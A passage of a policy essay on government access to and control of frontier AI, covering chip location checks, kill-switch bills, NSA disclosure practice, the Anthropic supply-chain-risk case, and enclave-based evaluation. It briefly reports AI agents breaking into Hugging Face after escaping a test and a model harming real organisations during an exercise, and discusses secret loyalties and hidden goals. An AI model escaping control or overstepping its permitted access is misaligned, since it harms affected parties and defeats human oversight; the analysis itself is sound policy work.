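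| Cloud provider | Customers and their computing use; sometimes their data | One customer or a whole data centre | Customer records, the power to shut firms down and possibly model weights |
| Chip with a location check | The chip's identity and rough location | Nothing | A map of chips, and perhaps the ability to fake results |
| Chip with an operating licence | The chip's identity and the state of its licence | Any chip whose licence lapses | The power to disable many companies' chips |

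### How a chip proves where it is

The leading proposal for chips is a location check, meant to catch people smuggling American AI chips to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists three approaches: satellite positioning built into the chip, signals timed over a network, and geofencing, which is the only one that interferes with the chip's work because it limits what the chip can do outside a set area.

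The timing method relies on servers at known places, called landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that a landmark sends the chip a signal, and the time until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal must travel there and back, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within roughly 500 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

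A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not closer. The action fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles and that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The easiest way to cheat is to fake the chip's identity. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract this key. A computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Beijing. They propose recognising chips by small physical differences, and their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. This would hide its location, but the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

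CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University, concludes that timed signals backed by physical inspections are the most robust feasible system. According to the assessment, they should produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also keep a live map of the world's AI chips out of government hands, although that party would still have to protect the map.

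### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers under US export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

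Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip to argue that built-in controls create "single points of failure". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and noted that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

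The argument is strong against a remote stop but applies much less to a location check, which cannot halt anything. A timed signal reveals only where a chip is, not what it computes. The action fund adds that a location check could use published methods and a software update instead of Clipper's secret cipher and special hardware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a flaw in the update could create a security hole, but so could a flaw in any other software that Nvidia sends to its chips.

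The action fund's reply quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but it leaves out the word "optional", which began Nvidia's sentence. Nvidia therefore had not conceded the point for a mandated check, which a chip's owner could not lawfully turn off.

Nvidia has since built an optional version itself. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes customer-installed software that can indicate which country a chip is in. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* reported that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the US chip security bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the bill's requirements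 "potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's deeper worry is probably commercial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia sees back doors and tracking as the same problem, a loss of trust among foreign customers. The industry made this argument against Clipper too, and it applies better to chips than to inspections of model weights, because the customer owns the monitored device. China's accusation also shows that a proposal alone can cause suspicion, since Nvidia was answering questions about a back door before any law required even a location check.

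### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Act. Negotiations were still under way on 18 November, and the final text was expected in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

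The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered in the House in June, covers only exported data-centre chips. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of checking that the chips had not gone to a forbidden destination. The check could be a timed signal, an on-site audit, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so data centres without an internet connection could comply. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise visits, and that periodic audits would give smugglers time to move chips.

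The June text of the bill does not provide for a remote kill switch, although Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the bill did. Under the text, nothing in the bill may be read to "direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch. This removes any duty to impose one but does not clearly ban it, so the action fund overstates when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Another clause lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips.

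The fund also plays down the government's role when it writes that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could verify locations itself and keep a record of where every covered chip was and who was using it. This may be reasonable for a law against smuggling, but such a central record would attract spies. Congress could remove much of the doubt by making the clause on kill switches an outright ban and setting a security standard for the record.

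### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals go beyond location. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, for chips that would not run without a valid operating licence. Under another 2024 proposal, summarised by Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and a chip would slow down or stop if its licence expired. The proposal included a warning that criminals might attack the mechanism.

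A location check could be a step towards requiring licences to operate advanced chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster wanted chips not to start up unless they were properly licensed. He now plans a bill for the new year that would require operating licences for advanced chips. Buyers therefore have some reason to fear that more controls will follow a location check, though this does not make the narrower check dangerous in itself.

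Licences enforced by the chips are the only kind of stop that could work if a thief runs stolen weights on their own computers. The developer cannot switch the model off in that case, and no cloud provider is involved.

Every honest user would also depend on the licensing system. An attacker could shut down users' chips by blocking renewals for long enough, without sending a false command. A long renewal period would protect users against short failures but would make the licence useless in an emergency. Chips could be made to keep running when they lost contact with the regulator, but then a smuggler could evade the licence by disconnecting them from the network.

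### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the US government order an AI system to be slowed or shut down. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to use these controls, but the companies would operate them.

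The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but that request would not suspend the order. It could also go to court within 60 days.

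An emergency order requires a "covered incident". The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes a model pursuing an unintended goal, with no minimum harm, so a minor malfunction could arguably qualify. However, it excludes events during structured testing. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. That incident began in a test, so for the break-in to count, the government would have to argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear across such proposals who decides, what shuts down and when a shutdown is justified.

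A switch operated directly by the state would help mainly when a company could not or would not act. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an imagined AI system that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers. A software switch on those servers might fail too, so cutting the power would be more dependable. Refusal seems less of a problem, at least in the United States, where Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June directive within hours.

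That directive was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off every customer, so a stop can affect far more people than it targets. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

A false command could do much more harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. An enemy who controlled a state's remote stop could cause such a failure deliberately and choose when it happened. If the company has to carry out each order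 itself, its staff can at least telephone the department to confirm that the order is genuine.

Narrower stops would reduce the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent by blocking the credentials it needs. The AI Kill Switch Act likewise directs the department to consider slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or earlier version. It also directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the clause on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. Adding the infrastructure instruction to that clause would make officials ask which hospitals and utilities depend on a model before they shut it down.

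## What if governments misuse their access or compete for it?

A government can do harm through its access to AI systems even if nobody breaks in and every official follows orders. It may exploit a weakness it was supposed to help fix, or use access to reward friends and punish critics. Other governments may then demand the same access.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. These jobs conflict when the agency finds a flaw in a product that both Americans and foreigners use. If it tells the manufacturer, everyone becomes safer, including the people it spies on. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw, but so can any criminal or foreign state that finds it.

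The agency has chosen differently at different times. It promoted Dual EC, the random number generator with a probable back door. But in January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. Obama did not do so, and in 2016 the NSA brought its offensive and defensive work closer together. The main argument for combining them is that people who break into systems for a living are good judges of whether a system is secure.

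The same argument explains why Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. But testing a model's hacking ability is close to using that ability. If testers ask a model to search widely used software for flaws and it succeeds, the agency gets a list of flaws that it could report or exploit.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws it discovers. Under a charter published in 2017, an agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, and against the effects on American companies and relations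 with other countries. It can inform the manufacturer, keep the flaw secret, or do something in between, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the details. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. The percentage is also little guide to how important the other 9 per cent were. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years before it warned Microsoft.

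The process has gaps that matter for AI. It can exempt flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement with an outside partner, and a developer that shares an unreleased model will probably want such an agreement. The FBI did not submit the method that opened the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone, because it had not bought the technical details. The process also seems designed for dozens of flaws a year, and officials could not debate each one if a model found thousands.

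### Who hears about a weakness first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

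Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

The companies had good reasons for secrecy in December, because no single manufacturer can repair a weakness in the mathematics and organisations need time to replace the affected encryption. But between the private report and the public warning, the US government knew about weaknesses unknown to other governments and most of the public. It is unclear how long this lasted, how much technical detail the government received, and whether the weaknesses would help it to read anyone's messages.

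The NSA's next step was consistent with its defensive job, since an agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that the agency announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch quickly to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. But replacing encryption does not protect messages already intercepted and stored, so a weakness can remain useful to spies after the warning.

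*NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering limits on cryptography research that uses AI. Such limits might keep new attacks away from criminals, but they might also leave the NSA with discoveries that independent researchers would have published. Outsiders could not easily tell which purpose mattered more. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts argue that limits would damage national security. The joint statement takes a similar view, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

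### The "supply chain risk" label

The best-documented case of a government punishing an AI developer began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The contract terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed.

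In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department's other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger.

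Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the government had never before applied this label to an American technology company.

The department first justified the label partly by claiming that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered, but later abandoned this claim. Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce its restrictions on that use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because the company had criticised the government in the press.

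On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. The judge accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but objected to penalties that went much further. She found no sign that officials really expected Anthropic to sabotage its models. Officials had continued to negotiate with the company after announcing the measures.

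But the department had also labelled Anthropic under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that label. In April the court refused to suspend it, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it refused tasks the contract allowed.

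Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability were enough, the government could label any AI developer a supply risk. The majority also relied on doubts about Anthropic in particular, but those doubts came from the same dispute that the judge in California had considered.

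Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

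The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and the department did not ask to inspect the model. The dispute still matters for access because a government can put the same pressure on a company that refuses an inspection. RUSI points out that a company with this label has little power to decline a request for "voluntary" access. Inspection might also have helped settle the dispute. If the department really feared sabotage, independent experts could have examined the version it was using, although no current method can prove that a model has no hidden goals.

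### Documented abuses and feared ones

The Center for American Progress describes several worse abuses that the Trump administration could commit, but it argues that no president should have sole control over the release of new models.

| Kind of misuse | What is documented | What critics fear |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a critic | One court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic; another upheld a similar label | Companies will accept any request for access to avoid the same treatment |
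| Favouring a party | No publicly known case | The Republican National Committee gets new models before an election as a "trusted partner", and its Democratic counterpart does not |
| Favouring a company | The government restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another, but nobody has shown that it did so to help a rival | A president blocks one company's model and approves that of a rival in which his family has invested |
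| Controlling answers | A public order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to avoid buying "woke" AI | Officials secretly demand changes to a model's answers before they let the company release it |

The fears about parties and companies are speculative, but the secrecy of the American framework makes them hard to rule out. If a list of trusted partners is secret, a party left off it may never find out. A government that owned shares in a developer would profit from restricting the developer's competitors. RUSI notes that Trump has favoured buying stakes in AI companies, as the government did with the chipmaker Intel.

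Governments have misused surveillance for political purposes, a risk that matters most for access to logs. The FBI tapped the phones of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. in the 1960s. In Poland, researchers found that someone had repeatedly used Pegasus spyware to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. The Polish government had bought Pegasus, officially to fight crime. These cases are more serious than those of the NSA employees who looked up their partners, because an audit is less likely to stop an abuse that the government itself wants.

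### The danger of leaving companies alone

Supporters of mandated access can reply that if governments stay out, a few unelected executives will control these systems. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before answering questions about controversial subjects.

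Users could see both of these problems, but a carefully trained bias might be much harder to spot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that developers could give models secret loyalties, so that a system used by an army or a civil service would serve one person at a critical moment. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to find such a loyalty, but inspectors with access to the training data and the model's internal states would have a better chance.

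This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company inspect its models, but a weaker one for giving that power to the executive alone, because Davidson and colleagues also worry about heads of state using AI to escape the limits on their power. An official who wanted models to be loyal to the president would have no reason to report finding that loyalty. Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's "veto power" has a similar limit. Elected governments should set military policy, but that does not entitle them to punish a company for saying publicly what its product cannot safely do.

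### Britain's order to Apple

If one state can demand access, others will want it too. Abelson and colleagues warned in 2015 that a company would struggle to satisfy several governments at once, and Apple later ran into this problem. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered the company to provide a way into backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the decryption keys only on the user's devices. The *Washington Post*, which revealed the order in February, reported that it covered users worldwide. British law forbade Apple to confirm that the order existed.

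Apple did not build the access. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and announced that existing British users would have to turn it off. This made British users' backups less secure but did not give Britain access to foreigners' backups. Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

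American officials objected strongly, and Trump compared the order to something China would do. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September that covered only British users.

Diplomatic pressure from a powerful ally appears to have protected Americans, while British users lost the setting. People in a small country without that influence might have had no protection. The comparison with AI models is only partial, because a British inspection of an American model would not expose anyone's private files. But it would give a foreign government knowledge of an American company's most valuable product, and the US government soon showed that it wanted to see such products first.

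### Who tests American models first

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. An explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

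A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official added a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and was working with the government to add others, including some abroad.

The security argument has some force, because if a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, each additional group of testers could leak it before the flaws are fixed. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and British experts could have helped find the flaws. The delay protected American systems but did some harm to an ally.

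Britain could do little in response, because developers gave the institute access voluntarily. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a *Telegraph* report of 11 October that the US administration had withdrawn its request. The request had kept a close ally out with no published legal basis, and the administration could make it again just as quickly.

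The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can fine a company that refuses access to a model sold in the EU. A company could still face conflicting demands if the Commission ordered an evaluation that the White House wanted to delay. RUSI expects American restrictions to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. American inspectors would then have less influence over the models that people abroad use.

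### What China requires

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to cooperate with state inspections. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can require any provider to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Providers must also give whatever technical and data support is "necessary". The rules do not list model weights, but "necessary" support is a broad enough term that officials could ask for them.

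Much of China's assessment concerns politics. Under a 2024 technical document, developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The first risk the document lists is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. China therefore openly requires the kind of control over answers that critics fear could be imposed secretly in the United States.

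Since September 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report software flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available or share them with foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, which had reported a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later found that the ministry's system passed reports to bodies linked to Chinese intelligence.

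American officials have criticised this arrangement because it could give Chinese hackers early knowledge of flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell their own government first, and it warned the public. But a foreign government may not find that difference reassuring, especially if it learned of the weaknesses from Washington. The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which is part of GCHQ, confirmed the discovery after the US briefed it.

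### Could allies share one inspection?

One inspection on behalf of several governments would spare developers repeated demands and reduce the number of people who handle a model. In a small precedent from late 2024, the British and American AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude before release.

Drug regulators have gone further. The United States and the EU used to inspect each other's medicine factories, but under an agreement that took full effect for human medicines in 2019, each now normally relies on the other's inspections. American officials first had to assess the inspectorate of every EU country, which took about two years. Both sides kept the right to carry out their own inspections when they have a reason to.

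Governments would find it harder to share inspections of AI models than of factories, because an inspector may find a hacking ability that the inspector's own government would like to use, whereas no government wants the contamination a factory inspector looks for. Britain would have to trust the United States to pass on such findings promptly, even if the NSA preferred to keep them. The United States would have to trust Britain not to lose the model, give its secrets to British companies or use it for spying. It would also have to trust British testing methods, even though Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during an exercise by the AI Security Institute. The Commission would have a further problem if it relied on either country's experts, because its independence rules mainly cover ties to AI companies, not loyalty to another government.

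Partners could check some of this themselves. If one government ran the inspection, the others could send observers, add secret test questions and repeat a sample of the tests through an API. Repeating tests would show whether the reported results were accurate, but it would not reveal a flaw that the lead inspector had found but not reported. RUSI argues that a shared standard for access would also help developers resist pressure from any one government, since they would no longer have to negotiate alone. That would require the United States to accept limits on what it can ask of American companies, which it seems reluctant to do, judging by its September request.

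## Can access be designed to limit abuse and theft?

Developers and governments would need to trust each other less if an inspection could reveal only what its purpose required. Engineers have built ways to test a model without giving the tester its weights and, in one recent trial, without showing the developer the test questions. Lawmakers can also limit who may order an inspection and how long it may last.

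### Inspection on the developer's premises

The simplest design brings the inspectors to the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and gives the inspectors a room and accounts with the permissions their tests require. The inspectors bring their own questions and software, and can examine internal states or retrain a test version. They leave with their results but no model files. This design is also the most mature. Resident inspectors have worked in American nuclear plants for decades, and three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

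For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on what can go wrong when outsiders test a model. They studied private evaluators, not government inspectors, but most of the dangers are the same. Their seven categories of risk are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the job ends. Working on site helps most against theft, because a thief would have to move a very large file through a network the developer controls. It helps less against a stolen password or an account that nobody closes. For these, they recommend giving each evaluator only the permissions the task needs and setting an end date for access.

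Someone also has to check the results before they leave, since detailed records of internal states could help a rival rebuild part of the model. If the developer checks them, it can hold back embarrassing findings. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the internal models of four companies and wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A legal mandate could instead follow METR's newer terms with Anthropic, which allow redactions only in categories fixed in advance. The mandate could also let a neutral reviewer settle disputes.

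The main weakness of on-site inspection is that the developer owns the computers and can record the test questions. Even an honest developer may accidentally let them into its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off its logging, but it has to trust the developer to obey.

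### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program in encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner cannot read. It gives outsiders two assurances, the first of which is secrecy. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory with a new key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

The second assurance, called attestation, lets an outsider check which program is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge. As the software loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and the chip signs the hash. An outsider who has the source code can compute the expected hash, compare the two and send data only if they match.

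Trask and colleagues use these assurances to run a secret test on secret weights:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on rented computers. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed hash.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator sends encrypted questions and any code for analysing the answers.
4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, if the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list and that none of these can send data out.
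5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The evaluator learns the model's answers, or only the scores if the two sides agree. The approved result could itself leak information about the weights from the enclave if the evaluator's program printed enough internal states, so the developer has to read the evaluator's code carefully.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first pilot in 2024 by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Both sides approved the code and could consult a shared log of every action. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the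 test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this pilot did not protect any real secrets.

In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, Google could not see the test questions or answers, and the testers could not see the model weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the usual practice, in which the developer can see the questions, to letting a student see an exam in advance. As part of the trial, the research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, using questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran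 a separate test of harmful content specific to Singapore.

The trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and the engineers could not replace it in time, so AVERI had to accept code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get the same hash. A Google service signed and checked the attestation report, and the computers were in Google's cloud. Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against them, but here the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested.

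Scale is another problem, because the trial used one Nvidia H100 chip and the largest models need many working together. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal secrets even if the messages were encrypted. Speed should be less of an obstacle, since the encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent.

An attacker with physical access to the hardware can also defeat its protections. Nvidia's protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that they could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by recording the traffic between a processor and its memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. In some cases these included the keys used for attestation,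 which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as a secure one.

Whose secrets are most at risk therefore depends on where the enclave is. On the developer's premises, the developer's staff could attack the hardware to read the test questions. In a government building, officials could attack it to copy the weights, and the government would in effect become another custodian. The developer's premises are the better place, because stolen questions would ruin a test but stolen weights could never be recovered. Inspectors could seal the computers and watch them during the test.

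### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography lets a regulator check a developer's claims without trusting any chip. The developer first makes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and publishes it or gives it to the regulator. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot later substitute different ones without detection. The developer then runs the model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the secret data behind the computation, that the committed weights produced a particular result from a particular input.

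Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the regulator check a sum without adding up its terms. The developer expresses the 2ⁿ terms as values of a polynomial in *n* variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. It then sums the polynomial over every variable except the first and sends the regulator the result, a polynomial *s*(*x*). The regulator checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) equals the claimed total, picks a random number *r*, and asks the developer to prove that *s*(*r*), a new sum with half as many terms, is correct. They repeat this step for each remaining variable. After *n* rounds, the regulator checks the one remaining value against the commitment.

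A developer who lies about the total has to send at least one false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a random *r* almost always exposes the lie. If the regulator picks each number from *p* possibilities, the chance of missing the lie over *n* rounds is at most *nd*/*p*. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so with *d* = 2 and a typical *p* of about 2²⁵⁵, the chance is negligible.

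*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to audits. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't adjust the model to suit the questions. The developer then runs the model on the test and proves that the score is correct.

Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported times, some of which appear below. A token is a word or part of a word. The original studies used different hardware and settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

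| What the proof covers | Size of model (parameters) | Time to produce it |
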